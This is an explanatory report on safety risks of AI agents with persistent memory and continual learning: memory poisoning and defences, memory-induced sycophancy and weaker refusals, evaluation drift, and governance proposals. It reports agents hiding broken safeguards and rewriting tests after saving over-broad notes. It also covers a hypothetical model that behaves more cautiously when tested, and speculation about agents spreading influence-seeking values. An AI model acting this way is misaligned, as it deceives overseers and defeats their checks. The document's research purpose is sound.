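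*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models a user's stored memories and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would cause failures. They also counted a model as failing a question if any of its three answers was bad, so GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that only about 26% of its individual answers were bad.

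The same benchmark includes questions where the stored memories should make no difference. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of these cases, for example when it used details of a user's education to answer a medical question. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3, so the fault is not inevitable.

### Remembered details and refusals

Harmless facts about a user can also make a model more willing to help with a harmful request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes an agent that knew its user went hiking. It interpreted a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires and answered it. The same model refused the request when it didn't have the memory.

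The researchers tested this with ten fictional users whose histories covered work, hobbies and plans, and contained nothing unsafe. Five memory systems each retrieved three memories per request. The models without memory received the same instructions and harmful requests, so the memories were the only difference. An automatic judge, which they checked against human ratings, decided whether each answer was harmful.

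| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Some changes were much larger than the averages. Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of requests about self-harm, and with memory it did so for between 20% and 40%. But the rate of harmful answers to requests for private information did not consistently rise, and it fell with some models and memory systems.

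A further experiment with GPT-4o supports the explanation that memories make a request look legitimate. The researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to the users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, as when a user with money trouble asked about a financial crime. For unrelated requests, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same or fell. Extra text alone would not produce this pattern.

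Guo and colleagues report that having the agent check for this kind of misplaced justification reduces the problem. All five models are now well behind the leading ones, so the exact rates may be out of date. The difficulty may remain, because context sometimes makes a request legitimate. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose probably has a good reason, and an assistant that ignored the nurse's profession would be less useful.

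### Memories that reach the wrong people

Software normally keeps people's memories apart by labeling each entry with a user ID and searching only the current user's entries. If that filter fails, or two people share an account, the agent may reveal one person's information to another or follow the wrong person's preferences.

The benchmarks above give an agent one user's memories at a time, so they don't measure how often this happens. In a control experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between test cases, and irrelevant memories then affected the answers 2 to 12 times less often. Most of a stranger's memories have little connection with the question, so the model is less likely to use them. A general instruction such as "don't ask for confirmation" is more dangerous if it reaches another user's agent, because it could apply to almost any task.

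In a shared store, an error can spread even when the software works as intended. Suppose one developer's agent repairs an out-of-date test and saves the rule "failing tests need updating" to the team's memory, where every colleague's agent can read it. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a single repair session led both Sonnet models to hide more than half of the broken safeguards. Copilot checks stored facts against the code, but this might not catch such a rule, because the rule was correct for the code it came from.

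Liang and colleagues leave testing memory shared between users to future work. The banking experiment gives some reason to expect errors to carry over, because each model could use lessons the other had written.

False entries can also come from what an agent reads. Web pages, files, tool results and messages from other agents may contain text written to influence it. If the agent saves that text, it can affect later sessions, even long after the source is gone.

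Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested a defence called CURATOR on small models that run on local devices. It scores each memory, *m*, as

*ρ*(*m*) = (*V* − *λH*)/*b*,

where *V* is the entry's expected usefulness, *H* is its expected harm, *λ* sets how much harm counts, and *b* is its size in bytes. The system keeps the entries with the highest scores and admits an entry from another agent only if its score is above a threshold. The estimate of harm takes account of where the entry came from, whether the agent's own later experience has supported it, and whether it resembles a planted instruction.

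Without this check, the planted entries succeeded 75% of the time, and every time when the agent searched its store exhaustively. CURATOR reduced their success rate to zero while keeping 97% of the accuracy of an agent with the full store. A filter based only on usefulness did not work, because attackers write false entries to look useful.

The defence depends on a reliable record of each entry's origin. Wu and colleagues note that a harmful entry becomes hard to distinguish from a useful one once an agent has rewritten it over several sessions. Checking origins also doesn't help with the memory trap, where the agent itself wrote the misleading entry after an honest conversation.

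### Could an agent's notes change its goals?

Some writers expect memory to have more serious effects as agents become more capable. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a new belief can change how an agent applies a goal without changing the goal. For example, an agent that aims to be honest and helpful to people would apply that aim very differently if it concluded that some AI systems count as people and saved this conclusion. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning how meat is produced.

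*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a related process called value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its separate values as examples of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone might begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. According to the essay, conflicts between goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, will probably make agents reflect in this way, though several other researchers disagree.

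With a memory store, such reflections can outlast the session, and a shared store can pass them to other agents. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread this way. An agent that wants lasting influence has a reason to leave notes that give later agents the same aim, while an agent without long-term aims does not.

The evidence for this chain of events becomes weaker with each step.

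| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent turns one event into a general rule | Direct, from simulated tasks |
| The rule changes its behaviour elsewhere | Direct, from simulated tasks |
| It reflects on its own values and saves a new conclusion | Anecdotes about chatbots that claim to be self-aware |
| The conclusion changes how it pursues its goals | An argument, by analogy with people |
| The new value spreads to other agents | Indirect, from chatbot personas that persuade users to copy them |
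| Values that seek influence spread most | An argument, with a few matching anecdotes |

The closest experimental result comes from a variation on the permission tests. A user said "you should prioritize speed here" about one chore, and the Claude models recorded this as a standing goal in 77% to 99% of their notes, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions then rose from under 1% to between 51% and 72%. An agent can therefore turn a passing remark into a lasting priority, but here it applied the user's own priority too widely and did not reconsider its values.

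Herd says the anecdotes are weak evidence and calls for experiments. Researchers could already give an agent a memory store, let it work in a simulated environment for a long time, and test whether what it writes about its goals affects what it does.

### Does it help that people can read the memories?

All the memories in these experiments were text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a major advantage over changing weights. A person or another model can look through the notes for worrying goals, a filter can check what the agent has kept, and deleting the notes restores the original model. Activation memory doesn't have this advantage, because people can hardly read it.

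A reviewer can't always tell from reading a note whether it will lead to unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues found that permission notes rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. But some differences in wording do matter. When Sonnet 4.6 began with a longer user profile in memory, fewer of its notes stated a standing rule, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. A reviewer who removed standing rules could therefore prevent some of the harm.

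Automatic review has similar trouble. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which memories would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Most scored below 70% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. In the refusal experiments, many entries were true and harmless in themselves, like the fact that a user enjoys hiking, so a reviewer would have little reason to delete them.

A system can instead leave out memories that seem irrelevant, but it will lose useful ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that kept only memories similar enough to the question. Its strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% and stopped irrelevant memories from affecting answers, but it also raised the agents' failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Using a language model to choose the memories lost far fewer useful ones but hardly reduced sycophancy.

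Correction works better when users can see that something is wrong. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* proposes linking each reply to the memories behind it and letting users restrict a memory to certain topics. With those links, the companion's user could have found the entry that recorded an occasional activity as a habit. Links would help less with flattery, because a user who is told that a mistaken belief is correct has no obvious reason to check which memories led to the reply.

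Deletion has the strongest support. The weights never changed, so an agent without the note should behave like the agents in the no-memory tests, most of which rarely took unsafe actions. But someone has to find every copy, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that tracing and deleting entries takes more work as a store grows. An agent with access to its own files could also copy its notes and pass them on before anyone removed them. And deleting a note doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent rewrote a test to accept a broken permission check, the rewritten test stays in the codebase and keeps passing.

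## What do safety tests still show once an agent keeps learning?

A company usually tests a model before release and assumes the results describe the product. If the model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests in March, the company expects about the same from the product in June. This works only if the model responds to a given request the same way at any time and for any user. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these two assumptions temporal and user invariance. Both roughly hold when the weights are fixed and the software stores nothing between sessions.

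A shared model that keeps training breaks only the first assumption, because everyone still has the same model but it is no longer the one the testers saw. Personal memory stores break both, because Anna's agent differs from Ben's and each differs from the agent the company tested, which had an empty store.

Government testing depends on the same assumptions. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece on learning during deployment, Fazl Barez explains that an institute usually receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases that same model. If the model learns from its users, Barez writes, the test has a "half-life", because each interaction may take the model further from the version the institute tested.

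### CodeBot, a hypothetical example

Barez illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default.

Over the next six months, CodeBot works with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Because training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, in which case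 even a new test would give a misleading result.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and its three problems are not equally well supported. The erosion of refusals has the closest real counterpart, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. As for growing knowledge, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 MIT study in which a small model updated its weights using training notes it had written. It went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. However, the researchers designed that process to improve the model, so ordinary use might change a model much less.

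Barez warns that if a developer tests CodeBot more often, the tests could become part of its training, so that it learns to pass them instead of learning to be safe. The developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then discarding the copy. But keeping only the updates that pass will gradually select models that do well on those particular questions, so the developer also needs new questions.

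Frequent tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers CodeBot's refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points. Comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal the drop, but after 500 updates the rate would be five percentage points lower. At the pace Cursor reported for Composer, one update every five hours, that would take about 104 days.

The developer therefore has to compare each version with the one it originally tested. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning software in self-driving cars, scores every weight update against the deployed version and counts the cases that got worse. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks in the paper's comparison does either. The count matters because the average score can improve while some cases become dangerous.

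### Alignment training has the same problem

Developers use reinforcement learning before release to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025, updated 2026), Stephanie Chan points out that this training also assumes a static model. Later learning changes the same weights, and no separate part of the model protects what the earlier training taught.

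Chan argues that this kind of training is too expensive to repeat. That seems too strong for a single shared model, since Cursor was running reinforcement learning every few hours. Cursor's updates were, however, far smaller than a full round of alignment training. The argument is more convincing for many separate models. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and nobody could fully retrain or test each one.

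### Testing what an agent becomes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. They want to know which kinds of behaviour agents could develop and which ones a particular agent is moving towards.

Testers would start many copies of the agent in a sandbox cut off from real users and give each copy a long simulated history. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. Simulated users can capture how an agent's answers influence what people ask it afterwards, which a recording of old conversations cannot. An agent that chooses its own tasks might behave differently if it realises it is being tested.

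The agent would receive feedback and learn from it as it would in the product. At regular intervals, the testers would pause its learning, measure what it can do and what it tends to do, and then let it continue. Testing 200 copies ten times each, with 3,800 prompts per test, would take 7.6 million prompts.

The testers would then train a monitor on the results. Each training example would contain the agent's state at one point, the interactions that followed and its measured behaviour afterwards. After release, the monitor would use a real agent's state and likely next inputs to predict, for example, whether the agent's refusal rate will fall below 95%. It should also report its confidence and flag agents that are becoming hard to predict or that someone may be manipulating.

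No one has built the whole system for a general-purpose agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one small example of forecasting, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. This example covers learning within a session, whereas a memory store may develop over years.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measures how the safety of agents with memory changes as they complete more harmless tasks. Agents without memory also became less safe later in the sequence because the tasks changed, so the researchers compared the two groups at the same points. Compared this way, memory still made agents less safe over time. Routine work had made access to passwords and similar credentials seem normal, and the growing memory store made the cues that might have led an agent to hide the credentials less prominent. A test with an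 empty memory store, or one run after only the first few tasks, would have missed most of this effect.

### Two reasons the forecasts could fail

A monitor can predict an agent's behaviour only if small differences in its state or inputs usually lead to small differences later. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning agents may instead be chaotic, like the weather. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference *d*₀ between two copies grows roughly as

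*d*(*t*) = *d*₀*e*^(*λt*),

where *t* is time and *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference starts at 0.001 and doubles every session. It reaches about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would allow only about ten more sessions of useful forecasts.

The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, called attractors. An agent with a note that its user likes harsh criticism might write harsher reviews, save them as evidence of that preference, and become even harsher. A copy that had a slightly different early conversation might settle into constant praise. If every simulated history leads to the same end state, testers learn nothing about the other.

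If 200 simulated histories all end well, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 15,000 people among a million users. This calculation assumes that the simulated histories resemble real ones, but an attacker would deliberately look for histories that don't.

It is still unclear whether real agents have either problem. The permission notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments show that a sentence in memory can sharply change what an agent does, but that alone is not chaos, which requires small differences to keep growing. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, shuffling the order of tasks suggested that the rise in unsafe behaviour came mainly from what the agents had stored and much less from the order they encountered it in. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting at least this kind of failure.

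Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Developers could use an update rule that makes differences between copies shrink over time. They could also limit an agent's experience to the range where forecasts are reliable, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that no general-purpose learning agent can avoid chaos and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this may be true, but researchers need to run the tests to find out. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete because, by their own account, a single pair of diverging histories can demonstrate chaos, but no number of well-behaved histories can rule it out. Even years of good results would therefore not fully answer the objection.

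Others think existing output filters are enough, because a filter can block an obviously harmful answer whether or not the agent has learned anything. However, the developer set up its monitors using the released version of the agent, so they may miss new kinds of failure or flag things the agent has since learned to do properly. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep the filters and add forecasts, because a filter may detect a new ability only when the agent uses it.

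The proposal has a similar aim to existing pre-release tests, in which testers fine-tune models and try to provoke bad behaviour, but those tests generally ignore what a particular agent will experience in use. One objection to the proposal is that users can already build agents in ways no developer could test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues largely accept this and regard tests over time as one part of the answer.

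Researchers who study simpler learning systems use a more direct method and rerun every test after each learning step. This works for one system with a few well-defined tasks, but it becomes impractical when an agent can do almost anything and learns separately for each user.

### How many prompts it takes to notice a change

Suppose a model refused 98% of harmful requests at release, and a tester wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 97%. The harmful answers would have increased by half, from 2% to 3%. The usual estimate of how many prompts each version needs is

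*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version. Larger falls are much easier to detect.

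| Refusal rate falls from 98% to | Prompts for one version | Prompts for a million memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3,800 | 3.8 billion |
| 95% | 585 | 585 million |
| 90% | 135 | 135 million |
| 80% | 45 | 45 million |

For one shared model, 3,800 prompts is a modest number. A company that released a version every five hours would need about 18,000 prompts a day, which is a tiny fraction of a popular product's traffic.

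Testing a million personal stores would take 3.8 billion prompts, and the stores would keep changing while the test ran. The company could use about half as many prompts by measuring the original agent very precisely once and comparing every store with that result. It would still get about 50,000 false alarms in each round if none of the agents had changed. A million is also small for a popular product. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, refers to hundreds of millions of users and histories spanning several years.

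The formula also assumes that every answer is graded correctly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results from two language models that judged whether agents had behaved safely. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Simple refusals are probably easier to judge than whole runs. But even if a judge made random mistakes on only 5% of answers, detecting the fall from 98% to 97% would take about 13,000 prompts per version.

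Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. These cost more to run than single-prompt tests, which makes testing every user's agent even less practical.

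### Sampling users and testing extreme stores

A company could detect a one-percentage-point fall in the average refusal rate without testing everyone, by testing the agents of 3,800 randomly chosen users with one prompt each. But rare failures would be hard to see in the average. If one agent in a thousand stopped refusing altogether, the average would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The company would need to sample about 3,000 stores to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those agents. Testing each with 45 prompts would take 135,000 prompts in total and would probably expose a collapse that severe. It would also produce around 150 false alarms, which the company could check with a second test. For a failure that affects one agent in 10,000, the company would need to sample about 30,000 stores.

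Real stores contain private information, so a company would need permission to use them or a way to test them without staff reading them. Invented stores avoid this problem but may leave out combinations that nobody thought of.

Testers can also build extreme memory stores, which might contain years of history, broad permissions, repeated requests for harsh criticism or long discussions of security flaws. The memory failures in earlier experiments suggest where to start. A deliberate search for failures, like the one Pulipaka and colleagues ran, efficiently finds what can go wrong, but a company needs a random sample to learn how often it does.

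Loading a memory store for a test is fairly simple. Pulipaka and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of long-term memories into the context window at the start of a conversation, judging by their extracted system prompts. A tester can do the same with memories about an invented user.

Some of these tests don't require the tester to know the right answer. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For an agent with memory, a tester could add that the user enjoys hiking and check that the agent still refuses to help with arson. The hard part is deciding which facts shouldn't matter, since some, such as a nurse's profession, sometimes should. Chan cautions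 that researchers have not yet tried metamorphic testing on systems that learn continually and that it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

### Looking inside the model

A tester might check whether the parts of the model that produce refusals are still intact, instead of asking CodeBot thousands of questions. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check them after every update and might find damage before the model's behaviour changed.

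Current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through many updates. They would also have to show that the 50 features are the only ones that matter, because a model could keep all of them and still learn a way around them.

An agent that learns only through its memory store keeps the same weights, so inspecting them would reveal nothing about what it has learned. The tester would have to look at the model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculations, while the model reads the store. Chan reports that probes, small classifiers that read these activations, can perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the computation. Probes could therefore run during real conversations, including those of users whose stores nobody has tested. If the weights also change, someone has to keep checking that the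 probes still work.

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that tries to determine whether an agent's memory caused a change in its behaviour. The monitor runs the agent again without the memory and compares the results, but does this outside the live service because doing it during every conversation would slow the product down. The experiments use attacks in which someone plants a harmful memory, so they don't show how well the monitor would detect a memory that was saved in good faith but is too broad.

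### Who tests agents with filled memory stores?

Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* reports that the company tested Claude's memory feature for safety before extending it to Pro and Max subscribers in October 2025. Anthropic checked whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users get around its safeguards. It found problems and adjusted the feature.

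The announcement gives no failure rates and doesn't describe the memory stores used in the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resembled a new user's memory or one built up over a year. Anthropic has also redesigned Claude's memory since then. The 2025 tests are good evidence that a developer can look for these problems before launch, but weak evidence about the current product.

OpenAI has published more figures about memory, but they measure its usefulness. *Dreaming* measures whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps its information up to date. An agent could do well on all three and still treat permission to delete a scratch file as permission to make a payment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users, which can reveal changes during a conversation. Those tests would need months of stored history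 to show the effect of memory.

Companies have also begun to check models at stages other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings after release. Monitoring could catch some failures that memory causes, but the reviews cannot cover memory stores that users haven't created yet.

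As of late November 2026, no government institute is known to have published safety tests of agents whose memory already holds information about a user. Several institutes have run joint tests of agents, so they already have much of what such tests need, including simulated users and automated judges. The most detailed public results on memory still come from academic experiments with invented users.

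## Should personalisation and general capability be governed separately?

A company can test one shared model thoroughly but can only sample a million memory stores. Differences like this lead many people to want separate rules for an agent that adapts to its own user and for changes in what a system can do for everyone. The argument has four premises:

- A change to one user's agent reaches one person, while a change to the shared model reaches everyone.
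- Users can agree to changes in their own agents but not on behalf of other people.
- People can find and undo a personal change more easily.
- Different people are able to test the two kinds of change.

Users should be fairly free to adapt their own agents, but providers should face stricter checks before they change the model everyone shares.

However, personalisation refers to whom a change affects, while general capability refers to what changes. One user's agent can learn a skill that would work for anybody, and a change to the shared model can be as trivial as mentioning goblins more often. The argument for separate governance applies best when personal changes are stored as notes and general changes are made to the shared weights.

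### How well the premises hold up

Good evidence supports the premise about reach. The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT for everyone, while a bad note in one developer's private store affects only that developer's agent. But an agent can also harm people who don't use it. If a note about scratch files leads it to send company money to an unverified account, the employer bears the loss.

The importance of consent is a moral premise, so experiments can't settle it. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an early policy proposal, would let users adjust the model only within national or international restrictions that nobody can waive and any further limits the provider sets. Someone who allows training of the shared model agrees to the use of their own chats, but nobody asks the other users whether they accept the result.

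Even that agreement could become less voluntary. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse.

The third premise is half right. A note is easier to undo than a change to the weights, but a fault in it may be harder to find. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days, whereas a single user whose agent has begun to flatter them may never notice.

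The shared model is easier to test than a personal agent, and users often can't tell from reading a note what their agent will do with it. This weakens the case for looser rules on personal agents. The argument's premises support different rules for the two kinds of change, but they don't show that weak rules are enough for personal agents.

### A line at the weights

Fazl Barez's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece separates memory from learning because someone can delete a bad document but can't reliably repair bad weights. Barez suggests four measures for models that update their weights in use:

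- The model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and the developer tests it again if it strays too far.
- The developer keeps a detailed log of what the model learned after release.
- The parts of the model responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed, separate from the parts that learn.
- Regulators watch the model's behaviour continuously instead of approving it once.

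The log would help investigators determine after an accident whether the original training, later learning or both caused the harm. The separation would be harder to achieve because current models store safe behaviour in the same weights as everything else. Barez says none of the four is fully developed.

A rule that covers only changes to the weights is easy to enforce, because an auditor can check for changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after a period of use. But an agent can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In the memory experiments, notes alone led Sonnet 5 to hide most of the broken safeguards. Barez is defining a problem with learned weights and does not claim that memory needs no rules.

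### Bounded and readable updates

Subramani and Arike offer a second view in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The series' safety essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, discusses how much updates can change an agent, whether people can read those updates and how many agents share them.

The essay calls an agent's updates unbounded if they let it drift arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested before release. It treats updates that are both unbounded and unreadable as the most worrying, with added danger when many agents share an opaque memory. Updates can be more or less bounded, readable and widely shared. Weight updates are usually less bounded and harder to read than text updates, but a weight update that people could interpret would be less concerning.

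Different uses would therefore be treated differently. The essay expresses hope that companies won't publicly release agents with unbounded updates. According to the essay, they may keep such agents internal, give trusted partners access for difficult work such as cancer research, and frequently release tested snapshots to everyone else. This arrangement could break down if open-source developers released unbounded agents that were much more capable. The essay also suggests that software could hold back each weight update until a monitor has approved the output it came from.

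Readable text also has a drawback. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent can copy those files and use them to start new agents without stealing any weights.

The harder problem is measuring how far an agent has changed. Counting changed weights doesn't work, because a tiny edit greatly improved a model's maths in the MIT experiment. Counting words doesn't work either, because a one-line note that says "don't ask for confirmation" is dangerous even though it is short and readable. Checking whether an agent has stayed within bounds requires testing what it does.

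### Judging the whole system

Pacchiardi and colleagues judge learning by how the agent's capabilities and tendencies develop, whichever part of the system has learned. A dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether it comes from a file or from new weights.

They would also add protections beyond their forecasts and output filters. Readable memory would let people inspect part of what the agent has learned, and users could report problems through channels like those for reporting the side effects of medicines.

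This view avoids the main weakness of drawing the line at changes to the weights, but it is further from being a rule. A regulator has to specify when a company must run a test, and a change to the weights is a much clearer trigger than a possible change in the agent's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are voluntary and leave the connection with regulation to future work.

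### Fast notes and slow training

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) combines parts of all three views in a layered design. New information goes first into memory outside the model, where someone can correct or delete it. If a pattern proves stable, the provider may later train it into the weights, but less often and with tests to check that older behaviour survives. A set of rules between these two layers governs the memory store, covering what the agent may write, who can retrieve it, where each entry came from, when it expires and how to delete it.

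Under this design, the `make check` correction would first be saved as a note. The provider would check whether the general habit behind it, looking for a project's own test command, helped in many projects before training it into a model. The distinction between changing the weights and changing memory still matters, as it does for Barez, but changes to memory would also be subject to rules.

Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour:

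*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome changes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 requests. After an update, the system answers 20 that it used to refuse and refuses 20 that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 0.4%, and the tester has 40 cases to inspect.

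Abbas and colleagues point out that if both versions answer a request, *D* doesn't capture changes in what the answer says. GPT-4o answered people both before and after its sycophantic update, so *D* could have been close to zero. The formula also compares each version only with the next, so it could miss a slow decline.

The paper reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the layers work as intended. Its advice to learn in memory first assumes that memory is the safer place for a mistake. Mistakes are easier to delete from memory, but a bad note can do harm as soon as the agent saves it.

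### The cost of freezing

Rules that slow learning have a drawback. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many systems should never stop learning after release. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning in general, including systems that don't involve language.

They give four reasons why a fixed system falls behind. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter what people like. The world also changes for other reasons, such as the release of new software libraries. Its operators' goals change, for instance after a new regulation. Finally, it meets situations that no finite period of training could have covered.

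Their best evidence is from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matched drivers with riders and kept updating itself from the results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, riders waited less, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments, which alternate between two versions in live use and compare the results.

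Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed system can become unsafe as the world changes. This is their reply to the objection that a fixed system is safer because people can test it fully. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version that operators can switch to if a learning system behaves unexpectedly.

But their claim applies only where a system still receives a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing. Completed rides come close to what Lyft wants, but thumbs-up ratings turned out to be a poor guide to what was good for ChatGPT's users. Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning, and object mainly to people deciding when it happens. Requiring human approval for every update to the shared model would therefore conflict with their proposal, but requiring monitoring and a fallback would not.

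In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues for language models that learn from their work. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and says the models learn almost nothing from it. HunterJay expects good notes to solve most of this problem, but Patel doesn't. Patel compares relying on notes to having a series of students each try the saxophone once and write advice for the next. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the advice becomes.

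Patel imagines that by late 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up, after which the base model absorbs what the agent learned. One person's approval would change the model for everybody, and there would be no separate personalisation stage to which lighter rules could apply. Patel also recognises that users could plant harmful behaviour this way. Weight training still needs so much data, however, that existing products have had to learn the same thing from millions of users.

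Patel thinks it would be unwise to lock in rules built around a single check before release, and prefers monthly or quarterly inspections if governments want to evaluate providers. Cursor reported a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, an inspector who tested one version each quarter would see about one in 430. Such inspections would have to examine how a company updates its model as well as the version running that day.

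### Three hard cases

The proposals agree about simple cases, such as a note on someone's favourite drink, but differ when a change is personal in one respect and general in another. The table applies the reasoning of each proposal to three such cases, which the proposals mostly don't cover.

| View | A skill file that a whole company shares | Private weights for one expert | A million personal agents that drift the same way |
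|---|---|---|---|
| Barez: the weights matter most | Delete or correct the file if it causes harm | Limit drift, log updates and keep testing | No special measures, since no weights change |
| *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*: bounds, readability and sharing | Keep it readable and watch how far it spreads | Restrict access to trusted users | Monitor the text of each store |
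| Pacchiardi and colleagues: behaviour | Test agents with the file loaded | Test this user's agent as it learns | Run simulated histories and monitor how agents develop |
| Abbas and colleagues: layers | Control who can write to it and record the origin of each entry | Start with notes and train only on what proves stable | Test for drift with memories loaded |
| Behdin and colleagues: keep learning | Keep updating it, with an earlier version as a fallback | Allow it if the user's feedback is reliable | Let it continue while monitoring it |

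### A skill file for a whole company

A shared skill file contains instructions that every employee's agent reads. It is text, so anyone can correct it, but a mistake reaches the whole company at once.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents benefit from other users' experience. Its system, ShareMem, pools procedures across users but keeps preferences private. A language model rewrites each lesson to remove personal details. For example, a shared entry might tell an agent to check which naming convention its user prefers, without giving the original user's choice. The agent then looks up the answer in its own user's memory.

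The table shows average scores out of 100 on a coding benchmark that tests whether agents remember instructions from earlier sessions.

| Model | Own memory only | Shared procedures, private preferences | Shared procedures and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 78.4 | 78.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 56.2 | 57.6 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 69.0 | 63.0 |

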